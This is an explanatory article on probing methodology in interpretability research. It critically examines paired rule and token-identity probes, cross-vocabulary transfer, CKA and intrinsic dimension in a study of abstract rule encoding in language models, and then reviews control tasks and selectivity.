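# Token-identity probes as controls for claims that language models encode abstract rules

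## Probes, tokens and abstract rules

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. One of the most common tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict some property of the input. Suppose a language model processes "cat dog dog cat" and a probe on its activations outputs the label ABBA, the pattern in which the first word returns at the end with a doubled word in between. The label could be correct even if the model doesn't represent this pattern. If the probe's training examples had the same animals in the same order, it only needed to recognise the words, and a language model's activations contain a lot of information about words.

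Some studies use two probes to test whether a model encodes an abstract rule. A rule probe predicts the pattern, and a token-identity probe predicts which word is at a specified position. If the pattern is readable and the word is not, the researchers conclude that the model represents the rule itself. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the activations contain and what a probe can compute from them.

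### Where the activations come from

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of one or a punctuation mark. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several tokens. Experiments on abstract patterns usually use only words that are a single token, so "word" and "token" are interchangeable in that context.

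The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running vector at every position, and that running vector is the residual stream. If hₗ is the residual stream that enters layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output, then

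hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

The residual update is what a single layer contributes, the state after the layer minus the state before it:

Δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ = aₗ + mₗ

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), unrolls this recursion to show that the residual stream at any depth equals the original embeddings plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

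In "cat dog dog cat", the residual stream at the last position starts as the embedding of "cat" and holds no information about the three earlier words, so it cannot contain the pattern until attention brings that information in. The embedding of "cat" stays in the sum unless a later layer writes a vector that cancels it, so the claim that the word has disappeared from the residual stream is a strong one. The same claim about a residual update is much weaker, because what one layer adds need not include the embedding. Readers of a probing study therefore need to know whether the researchers probed the stream or an update.

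### What a probe does and how to score it

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row for each possible label. Each row defines a direction in activation space, and the label's score measures how far h lies along that direction, plus a constant offset from b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce errors on labelled examples and does not change the language model. If a linear probe does well, flat boundaries are enough to separate the labels. A non-linear probe, usually a small MLP, can draw curved boundaries, so it can find properties that a linear probe misses.

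Barez and colleagues point out that when only a complex probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the activations encode the property or the probe computes it from something else. In the ABBA case, if the activations held only the four words side by side, a powerful enough probe could compare them and work out the pattern itself. It would then be highly accurate even though the model had not compared the words.

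A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would get. Chance is 50% for a rule probe that chooses between two equally common patterns, and 2% for a token-identity probe that chooses among 50 equally common words. An accuracy of 40% would be below chance for the rule probe but twenty times chance for the token-identity probe, so comparing raw accuracies doesn't show which property is "more" present. If some labels are more common than others, the baseline is the score from always choosing the most common one.

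Probes also have enough adjustable numbers to memorize their training examples, so researchers score them on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Researchers split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has served as the test, and average the five scores. A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe predicts it above chance on held-out data. The kind of probe must be stated because a property can be decodable for an MLP but not for a linear probe.

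If a researcher splits sequences at random into training and test sets, the same words usually appear in both. Ordinary held-out testing therefore usually doesn't show whether a probe works on new words, which is a serious gap when the claim is about abstract rules. To test this, the researcher can train the probe on sequences made of one set of words and test it on sequences made of another. The resulting accuracy is the probe's cross-vocabulary transfer.

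### What makes a rule abstract

For these experiments, an abstract rule must be a relation among positions that stays the same when the words change. ABBA requires the first two words to differ, the third to match the second, and the fourth to match the first, whatever the words are. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) pair "cat dog dog cat" with "oil pig pig oil", which are both ABBA but have no words in common.

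The definition can be exact. Let r(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) be the pattern of a four-word sequence, and let π be any substitution that replaces each word with another and never sends two different words to the same one. Then

r(π(x₁), π(x₂), π(x₃), π(x₄)) = r(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

Token identity behaves in the opposite way, since it changes with every substitution that touches the word in question.

A token is also distinct from its role, the place it fills in the pattern. "Cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB) both end in "cat", but the final "cat" fills role A in the first and role B in the second. Conversely, "cat dog cat" and "dog cat dog" end in different words that fill the same role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built pairs of inputs this way to vary the role and the token separately.

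The task used by Yang and colleagues also provides behavioural evidence, before anyone trains a probe. They gave Llama3-70B, an open-source language model, two complete examples of ABA or ABB and an unfinished third to complete. They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, and the examples within a problem shared none. The model got 95% right. Associations between particular tokens could not have helped, because the tokens were arbitrary, and Yang and colleagues consider reliable success on the task strongly suggestive of some form of symbol processing. It is at least good evidence that the model computes the relation somewhere. Finding out where, and whether the tokens are still represented alongside the rule once the model has worked it out, requires examining the model's activations as well as its accuracy.

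### The infant experiment behind ABA and ABB

The ABA/ABB design comes from developmental psychology, where Gary Marcus and colleagues used it in 1999 to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three experiments in detail. The infants first heard a two-minute stream of three-syllable sequences that followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" for ABA or "ga ti ti" for ABB. They then heard sequences of both patterns made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, and on average they listened 40% longer.

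Marcus and colleagues used new syllables in the test for the same reason that a probing study uses new words. Psychologists already knew that infants pick up statistical regularities in speech, such as which syllables tend to follow others. An infant who had learned only that "ti" often follows "ga" could tell familiar sequences from unfamiliar ones without grasping the pattern, but that knowledge would not help with new syllables such as "wo" and "fe". The experiment was also aimed at certain neural networks of the time, including the simple recurrent network. Marcus had argued that these networks could not learn such patterns because they could not represent variables, and so could not generalise beyond the items in their training.

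Using new syllables did not rule out every other cue. In the first experiment, the consonants in some ABA sequences ran voiced, unvoiced, voiced, as did those in some test items, so an infant could have followed the sounds. The second experiment removed this cue, and again 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the inconsistent pattern. But only ABB contained an immediate repetition, so the third experiment replaced ABA with AAB, which also contains one. All 16 infants showed the preference. Even then, an infant who took in only the last two syllables could have told the patterns apart, since only ABB ends in a repetition. Probing studies face the same sort of problem, because changing the vocabulary removes the words but may leave other cues in place.

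The finding about infants has not held up well. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. They found no difference in looking time between consistent and inconsistent patterns. Visser and colleagues then ran a much larger study, which used newly made syllables and included 650 infants aged five to twelve months from 30 laboratories in its analysis. Their Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence for no effect, and 30 of their 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. An earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies had found a positive effect on average, but it was far smaller than the 1999 effect, and results varied widely between studies.

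None of this damages the design. Whether or not seven-month-olds pass, a test on a new vocabulary still rules out success from memory of the old one, for any learner.

### Three hypotheses and two probes

For any given layer and position, a paired experiment should separate three hypotheses. The activations may carry only the words. They may carry only the rule, in a form that does not change with the words that express it, which is an invariant code. Or they may carry both. The simplest version of "both" is a factorised code, in which rule and token lie in separable directions, so that a probe can read either one and ignore the other. With well-made probes and no stray cues, the hypotheses predict different results:

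| What the activations carry | Rule probe, tested on new words | Token-identity probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words | Near chance | Well above chance |
| Only the rule (invariant code) | Well above chance | Near chance |
| Both (factorised code) | Well above chance | Well above chance |

The table leaves out the case where a model encodes the rule and the words jointly. For example, it might represent ABBA among animals along one direction and ABBA among household goods along another. A rule probe would then do well within each vocabulary but fail across them, as it would if the model encoded only the words. Poor transfer is therefore evidence against a word-independent code that this probe can read, but it does not show that the model has no trace of the rule.

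The table also shows why researchers use a token-identity probe. The rule probe can provide evidence against "only the words" on its own, by transferring across vocabularies. But a rule probe that transfers perfectly gets the same score whether or not the activations still encode the words alongside the rule, so researchers must measure the words themselves to tell an invariant code from a factorised one. The token-identity probe also provides a check on the rule probe. If a probe of the same form, on the same activations, cannot recover the word, it is harder to argue that the rule probe succeeds by recognising words. (Control tasks, which give words random labels, address the same concern in a different way.) Zhang and colleagues use the two probes together in this way, and predict that a rule-level representation should combine high transfer for the rule with lower recoverability of the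 token. An invariant code would fit that prediction, but a factorised code would not, even though its representation of the rule could be just as general.

Both probes measure whether information is decodable, not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe may also succeed through a feature that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A probe can therefore reach high accuracy for ABBA even if the model's output does not depend on the pattern.

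Low accuracy is even harder to interpret. The information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to read it, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. This matters for the paired design because its case for an invariant code depends on one probe succeeding and another failing. Probe accuracy also can't establish that the model uses the information. That requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the activations and check whether the model's output changes as predicted.

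## A paired rule-and-token experiment, step by step

Zhang and colleagues used both probes on the same layers of the same models, and their appendix describes the procedure in enough detail to check. They wanted to find the depth at which a language model turns information about particular words into information about relations between words. They concluded that the outer layers mostly preserve and pass on input features, while the middle layers reorganise those features into rules that carry over to new words. Their evidence about the middle layers includes the two probes and two geometric measures.

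### Building one item

The experiment uses two vocabularies, V₁ and V₂, that have no words in common. Every word is a single token. An item consists of two complete examples of a rule, followed by the first three words of another example. For the rule ABBA in V₁, an item might be:

> cat dog dog cat, sun cup cup sun, hat bee bee

The first example comes from the paper. The others are illustrations, and the commas are only there for legibility. The word that completes the pattern is "hat", but the item stops before it. The same rule in V₂ might give:

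> oil pig pig oil, red map map red, key jar jar

The researchers record the model's activations at the last word of each item, because that is the only position where attention can have brought in information from the whole item. Each item has two labels, one for each probe. The rule probe should predict ABBA for both items above. The token-identity probe should predict the last visible word, "bee" in one item and "jar" in the other.

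Zhang and colleagues used six rules for the probes: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. These are all the four-word patterns that start with A and use at most two letters, except AAAA and AAAB, whose first three words would all be the same. They made 20 sequences for each rule in each vocabulary, for 120 per vocabulary and 240 in total. Because every sequence is four words long, a probe can't distinguish the rules by sequence length.

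### The two probes

Both probes take the residual update Δₗ as their input. Zhang and colleagues chose it over the full residual stream because it removes much of the information that was already there before layer l. The rule probe is a linear classifier with six possible labels. For an item x with rule y, it computes

p(y | Δₗ(x)) = softmax(WₗΔₗ(x) + bₗ)

They trained this probe on the 120 items in V₁ and tested it on the 120 items in V₂. Then they trained a new probe on V₂, tested it on V₁, and averaged the two results:

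Acc(rule) = ½ (Acc(V₁→V₂) + Acc(V₂→V₁))

This average is the cross-vocabulary transfer for layer l. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of transfer against depth.

The token-identity probe can't work across vocabularies, since a probe trained to output "bee" or "cup" has no label for "jar". Zhang and colleagues therefore trained and tested it within each vocabulary and averaged the two accuracies. They used three-fold cross-validation, so each probe was trained on about 80 items and tested on about 40. The folds were stratified, so each had roughly the same mix of labels.

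They also compressed the updates before training this probe, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its position along those directions. They kept at most 200 of them. If Pₗ is the matrix of the directions kept and t is the last visible word, the probe computes

zₗ(x) = PₗᵀΔₗ(x)

p(t | zₗ(x)) = softmax(Uₗzₗ(x) + cₗ)

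When transfer is high and token-identity accuracy is comparatively low, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer contributes information about the rule and doesn't just preserve the visible words.

### Two geometric measures

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of activations without training a classifier. Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether items in V₁ are arranged in activation space in the same way as the corresponding items in V₂. They started with a table of similarities between every pair of items in V₁:

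K(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Two identical activation vectors get a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ sets the scale, and they based it on the median distance between items. They made a second table, L, for V₂, in which each item follows the same rule as its counterpart in V₁. CKA then measures how well the tables match:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

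The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) amounts to centring both tables, multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results, so CKA works much like a correlation between the tables. A CKA score near 0 means that the two arrangements are nearly unrelated, and a score of 1 means that they match except for scale.

CKA depends only on distances within each vocabulary, so it can equal 1 even when the V₁ and V₂ items are in completely different parts of activation space. Cross-vocabulary transfer is stricter in this respect, because a linear probe trained on V₁ works on V₂ only if the same directions separate the rules in both.

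The other measure is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each activation vector and its 20 nearest neighbours. If rⱼ(hᵢ) is the distance from vector hᵢ to its j-th nearest neighbour, N is the number of vectors and k = 20, the estimate is

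d̂ = [ (1 / N(k−1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( rₖ(hᵢ) / rⱼ(hᵢ) ) ]⁻¹

with i running from 1 to N and j from 1 to k−1. In a high-dimensional cloud, most of a point's near neighbours are at almost the same distance from it. The ratios are then close to 1 and their logarithms close to 0, which makes the estimate large.

Zhang and colleagues collected these activations from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, rather than from the rule sequences. The model answered 50 questions and generated up to 30 tokens for each, which gives at most 1,500 vectors per layer.

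### What Zhang and colleagues found

Their main model was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters. In its middle layers, the intrinsic dimension was lower, CKA between the vocabularies was higher, and the rule probe transferred better. Token-identity accuracy did not follow the same pattern. They read this as evidence that the middle layers represent the rule compactly and independently of the vocabulary.

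Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other models. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern over a shallower range of layers, and Qwen3-14B showed it over a broader one. In Llama-3.1-8B, rule information was also easier to recover in an internal region. The results for Gemma3-12B were noisier, and the researchers interpret its intrinsic-dimension curve as showing a broadly more constrained region rather than a single sharp minimum. They acknowledge that the measures don't produce identical curves in every model.

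The paper plots the accuracies of both probes but gives no numbers for them in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues write that token-identity accuracy lacks the pattern of rule accuracy in Qwen3-4B and is "comparatively less aligned" with it in Qwen3-14B. A token-identity probe that scored 90% at every layer would fit both descriptions. For Llama and Gemma, they explain why the token-identity control matters but don't describe its curve. The written results therefore support a claim that rule information rises in the middle layers, but they don't establish that token information is low there.

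### The case for the design

The strongest part of the design is its disjoint vocabularies, which prevent the rule probe from succeeding by identifying words. If transfer is well above the right baseline, the updates must contain some relational information.

Zhang and colleagues also controlled the length of the probe sequences, which removes an obvious cue that changing the vocabulary would have left in place. They used probes, CKA and intrinsic dimension, which have different weaknesses, and all three pointed to the interior of the network in five models from three families. Ablations that removed layers and attention heads also pointed to the interior.

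I think that's a reasonable defence of the claim that something relational happens in the middle layers.

The defence is weaker for the further claims that the model has inferred the rule from the examples and that its representation no longer encodes which words appeared. Zhang and colleagues do not report the problems below, which are inferred from their published method.

### The visible prefix gives away most of the rule

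With six equally common rules, guessing gives 16.7%. But the last three words of every item already rule out four of the six:

| Pattern of the last three words | Rules still possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | AABA, AABB | hat hat bee |
| ABA | ABAA, ABAB | hat bee hat |
| ABB | ABBA, ABBB | hat bee bee |

A probe given only the pattern of these three words could always narrow the rule down to two options and would be right half the time, without using the two complete examples. Identifying one of six rules takes log₂6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and the prefix supplies log₂3 ≈ 1.58 of them. The examples are needed only for the last bit, which is whether the fourth word fills role A or role B.

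The probe would beat chance even if the updates indicated only whether the last word repeats the one before it. A repetition narrows the options to two rules and no repetition narrows them to four, so the probe would score ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ¼ = 33%, twice chance.

Accuracy must therefore exceed 50% to be evidence that the model inferred the rule from the examples. An accuracy of 45% would be well above 16.7%, but a model that ignored the examples entirely could also produce it. Sampling error raises the threshold a little further. If the 240 test items were independent, a probe that used only the prefix would usually score between about 44% and 56%.

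A score of 50% would still show that the probe has information about which words match, since it needs that to tell "hat bee bee" from "hat bee hat" in an unfamiliar vocabulary. Matching is a relation in the sense these experiments need, but it isn't the four-word rule. A simple fix would be to score the probe separately on each row of the table. Only two rules are possible within a row, so any accuracy reliably above 50% has to come from the examples.

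### A rule or an upcoming answer

Accuracy above 50% would leave another ambiguity, because the probe could be detecting the model's upcoming answer instead of the rule. The model predicts the next word, so its activations may already contain information about the answer, which depends on the rule.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb separated a word's role from the correct answer in a simpler task. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on items with one complete ABA or ABB example, followed by the first two words of another. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last position of items that followed one rule, and tested them on items that followed the other. A probe trained only on ABA items could be picking up either the word in role A or the correct answer, because they are the same word.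 Testing it on ABB items can distinguish the two, because the correct answer there is the word in role B.

Probes on layers 0 to 4 transferred perfectly by role, so they pointed to the wrong answer every time. Probes on layers 7 to 11 did the reverse. Probes could decode information from both sets of layers, but the information was different, and measuring accuracy within one rule would not have revealed the difference.

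Zhang and colleagues' items would allow a similar test. When the prefix is AAB or ABB, the last visible word fills role B, so a fourth word in role B is a repetition and one in role A is a switch. When the prefix is ABA, the reverse is true. A researcher could train a probe on the AAB and ABB items to predict the role of the fourth word, then test it on the ABA items. A probe that had learned the role would still work, while one that had learned "the next word repeats this one" would be wrong every time. The six-way accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report does not distinguish between these possibilities.

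### The two probes are not identical

Zhang and colleagues call the token-identity probe "analogous" to the rule probe, but the two use different features, splits and amounts of training data, and some of these differences matter more than others.

The PCA step probably matters least. If the researchers applied PCA to each vocabulary separately, the limit of 200 components discards nothing, because 120 points can vary along at most 119 directions. If they applied it to all 240 items together, the limit would discard only the directions along which the items vary least.

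The amount of data is a bigger concern. The rule probe trains on 120 items, 20 for each label. The token-identity probe trains on about 80, split among the words that can come last. Appendix C doesn't give the number of words in each vocabulary. If there were 20 and each came last equally often, the probe would have about four training items per word. Low accuracy could then reflect too few examples rather than a lack of token information. Without the vocabulary size, readers also can't work out this probe's chance level, so they can't tell whether a given accuracy is low.

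Zhang and colleagues' splits, however, arguably give the rule probe the harder test, because it has to work on words it has never encountered, while the token-identity probe is tested on the vocabulary it trained on. This doesn't cancel out the token-identity probe's smaller training set, and readers can't work out the net effect from the description alone.

Comparisons within a single curve are safer. If token-identity accuracy falls between layer 5 and layer 15, the fall can't be due to the number of training items, which is the same at both layers. The mismatch makes it hard to interpret the height of one curve relative to the other. It would help to train the token-identity probe on the embeddings of the last words, using the same 80 items. Those embeddings certainly contain the word's identity, so the result would show how high this probe can score when that information is present.

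In a separate analysis, Li and Webb used a different kind of control. They paired contexts that followed different rules but ended in the same token, so the token's identity could not explain a difference between the activations at that position. Matching items this way would reduce the need to compare two probes with different labels.

### A layer can leave the word out of its update without erasing it

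Even if token-identity accuracy in the middle layers really is near chance, the residual stream may still encode the last word, because an update doesn't have to repeat information the stream already contains.

Suppose the stream entering layer 15 contains a vector e for "bee", and layer 15 adds a vector r that depends only on the rule. The token-identity probe fails on the update, which is just r, but the state after the layer is e + r, which contains both the word and the rule. A model could do this at every middle layer without losing the word. Zhang and colleagues' two curves would look exactly as their hypothesis predicts, but the residual stream would hold a factorised code rather than an invariant one.

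Conversely, token-identity accuracy on the updates could be high at the layer that erases the word from the stream. To erase "bee", a layer has to add −e, and a probe could easily identify the word from that update because −e is as distinctive as e.

The update Δₗ is a sensible input for studying what each layer contributes, and Zhang and colleagues describe it that way. Their conclusion that the middle layers form vocabulary-invariant representations is harder to support, because later layers receive the whole stream, not just the update. Running the same two probes on hₗ₊₁ as well as Δₗ would show whether the word can still be decoded from the stream.

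CKA partly fills this gap, because Zhang and colleagues computed it on the states rather than the updates. If differences between words dominated the distances within each vocabulary, the two tables of similarities would be unlikely to match. Higher CKA in the middle layers suggests that shared structure accounts for more of the distances there. It doesn't show that the states have lost word identity, which could still be decodable from directions that contribute little to the distances.

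### Length may contribute to the alignment

It is also unclear what the shared structure is. For CKA, Zhang and colleagues used a different set of rules, three with three words (ABA, ABB and AAB) and three with four (ABAB, ABBA and ABBB), with 50 sequences per rule in each vocabulary.

Each pattern has the same length in both vocabularies, so length alone can produce alignment. If activations reflected only pattern length, all the three-word items in each vocabulary would sit at one point and all the four-word items at another. The two tables of similarities would then be identical and CKA would be 1, even though ABA, ABB and AAB were indistinguishable.

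Real activations surely contain more than length, and the presence of this cue doesn't show that it caused the rise in the middle layers. To cause the rise, length would have to account for a larger share of the distances there than in the outer layers, which could happen if differences between words shrank while the difference in length stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues removed length from the probe set because they considered it a trivial cue, and they could remove it from CKA by reusing the six four-word rules. Until they do, the alignment is weaker evidence about rules than the cross-vocabulary probe.

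### Low dimension is not a reliable sign of abstraction

The agreement between intrinsic dimension and the other measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because intrinsic dimension was measured on maths problems. It therefore can't confirm that the model represents ABBA compactly. At most, it shows that the same region of the network has a distinctive geometry on a different task.

Other researchers have also linked abstraction to the opposite geometry. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five 32-layer language models, including Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested. They recorded the state at the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed corpus. Intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in every model, and in four of the five the peak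 began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20.

Probes for grammar and meaning reached or approached their best accuracy at the peak, while probes for surface features, such as which words were in the input, did worse there. The peak was much smaller on shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so it seems to reflect something the models had learned about language. If low dimension were a general sign of abstraction, dimension should have dipped in these layers.

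The two sets of results may not directly contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues also found a second, usually smaller peak near the end of each network, with lower values between the peaks. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, which included a preliminary analysis of one language model, had placed the key semantic processing in that lower stretch. Cheng and colleagues suggest that method may partly explain the disagreement, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over the tokens in a sequence and used a different kind of classifier. Zhang and colleagues used a third method, pooling successive states from the same generated answers. Estimating intrinsic dimension on the rule sequences themselves, at the layers where the rule probe transfers best, would at least tie the measure to the rules it is supposed to help explain.

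## How a probe can memorise words

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule probe on new words because a probe can otherwise score well by memorising which label goes with which word. A small example shows how. Suppose a researcher wants to separate ABBA from ABAB, and by accident every ABBA item ends in "bee", "jar" or "cup" and every ABAB item ends in "hat", "map" or "sun". Write e(bee) for the embedding of "bee", and let a linear probe use the direction

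w = e(bee) + e(jar) + e(cup) − e(hat) − e(map) − e(sun)

If the six embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the score w · h is +1 for the first three words and −1 for the others. The probe is then always right, even on held-out sequences that use the same words in the same way. It would work even on the bare embeddings, before any layer has compared one word with another.

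The right angles simplify the arithmetic but aren't necessary. If n word vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any n scores we choose, some direction w produces them. A 4,096-dimensional activation space can contain up to 4,096 linearly independent vectors, and a rule experiment may use only a few dozen words. A linear probe can therefore memorise an arbitrary labelling of a small vocabulary, so choosing a simple probe is not enough to prevent memorisation.

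In a rule experiment, the researcher can remove this shortcut by using every word equally often under every rule. Natural language can't be balanced this way. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe for parts of speech can label many words correctly from memory. This is why the standard check on memorisation came from research on grammar.

### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. Their probes used ELMo's activations for each word in a sentence to predict that word's part of speech from 45 possible tags.

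They then built a matching control task. For every distinct word v in the vocabulary, they drew a random tag C(v), with common tags more likely to come up. Every occurrence of v then carried that tag, whatever the sentence:

f(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus counts as an adverb. Nothing that ELMo learned about English can predict this. The probe has to identify the word and remember its label, and it can only guess when a test word did not appear in training. If s is the share of test occurrences whose word appeared in training, and g is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the highest score to expect is

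ceiling = s + (1 − s)g

With s = 95% and g = 20%, for example, the ceiling is 96%. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy(real task) − accuracy(control task)

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, show why accuracy alone can mislead:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
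| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the four probes have almost the same accuracy. On random tags, the large MLP beats the ordinary linear probe by more than 20 points, so its high accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Making the MLP smaller raised selectivity a lot and barely lowered accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. With dropout, the selectivity of an MLP with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

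Low selectivity means that a probe could have reached its high accuracy on the real task by memorising, but it doesn't show that the probe did so. The large MLP reaches 92.8% when memorising is the only option, but it may do something else when the labels have a pattern. Similarly, the linear probe's 71.2% doesn't mean that 71.2 points of its accuracy on the real task came from memorising.

### Whether memorising deserves a penalty

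In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probing needs controlled baselines but objected to the control task. They argued that random tags remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same tag in a control task. The best possible solution to the control task is also trivial, because it only has to look up each word's label from training and guess the most common label for new words. This needs no learned parameters and reaches the ceiling given above. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at lookup, and Pimentel and colleagues question why anyone should want that, since learning words is itself largely memorisation.

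The objection is persuasive for parts of speech, because knowing that "the" is a determiner is part of knowing English, and a representation that makes this easy to read is useful. It is much less persuasive for abstract rules. The pattern ABBA stays the same whichever words fill it, so any association between "bee" and ABBA must be an accident of the dataset. A researcher who claims that a model represents the rule therefore has good reason to discount accuracy that depends on such associations.

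Pimentel and colleagues also make a deeper argument, which does apply to rules. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that the activations R provide about the label T. A probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average error in bits. A smaller error gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang's worry that the probe has "just learned the task" then no longer applies, because learning the task from the activations is the same as extracting the information.

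Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a model never gives two different inputs the same activations. Under that assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the input does. The words "cat dog dog cat" fully determine the pattern ABBA, so the activations of any model that meets the assumption contain full information about that pattern, even if the model never compared the words.

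Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should study ease of extraction, meaning how easily a limited probe can recover the property, though they don't define ease precisely. This is a good reason to keep using restricted probes, because a linear probe that succeeds on a rule at least shows that the model encodes the rule in a form that a simple later computation could read.

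Their own baseline replaces random labels with real ones and takes away the context. They compare the information in the activations with the information in the word alone, W, and call the difference the gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; W)

One study compared the multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. It estimated that BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of them. For grammatical relations between words, BERT gave more information in every language, but the gain was at most about 12%. Most of what probes read from BERT on these tasks was available from the words themselves.

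In a balanced rule experiment, the last word alone provides no information about the rule, so I(T; W) is zero and everything the probe extracts counts as gain. Researchers can check the balance by training the rule probe on the last word's embedding, where it should do no better than chance.

### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Control tasks are meant to measure the probe, but a probe's accuracy on them also depends on the activations it is trained on. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer. They then reset all of the model's weights to random values and trained the probes again. A linear probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and an MLP's fell from 69.58% to 45.71%.

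Accuracy on random tags fell even more with Li and colleagues' new method, from 74.48% with the trained model to 7.66% with the reset one. Instead of using a separate classifier, this method trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors that prompt GPT-2 itself to output the label. It ranked worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model, but best by how little it could learn from a model with random weights. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

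Hewitt and Liang's figures also support this. Besides ELMo, they probed an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a linear probe's score on random tags: 75.7% for the untrained network, 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. Unlike in GPT-2, words were easier to identify from the untrained network than from the trained layers, probably because the untrained network did not change the word vectors much.

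This makes it risky to compare selectivity across layers. Between ELMo's first and second layers, a linear probe's accuracy on real tags fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while accuracy on random tags fell by 6.0 points. Selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 only because accuracy fell on the random tags, which are the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify in the second layer, so a probe that still does well there must rely more on other features. That's a fair inference about what the probe relies on, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech any better.

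Suppose a rule probe scores 80% at both layer 5 and layer 15, while its accuracy on random word labels drops from 75% to 40%. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, rises from 5 to 40 points. A graph of selectivity would make it look as if an abstract rule had emerged in the middle of the network, though rule accuracy hadn't changed.

Plotting the real and control scores separately avoids this mistake. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses selectivity to track what a language model encodes during training, and shows both scores. The control scores barely changed, so for many properties the selectivity curve has nearly the same shape as the curve of real scores, shifted up or down. The paper also reports negative selectivity for two grammatical properties, the length and depth of links between words. Both were harder to read than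 the word's identity, so the probe did better on random labels than on real ones. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that the property is missing. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training.

### How a control task differs from a token-identity probe

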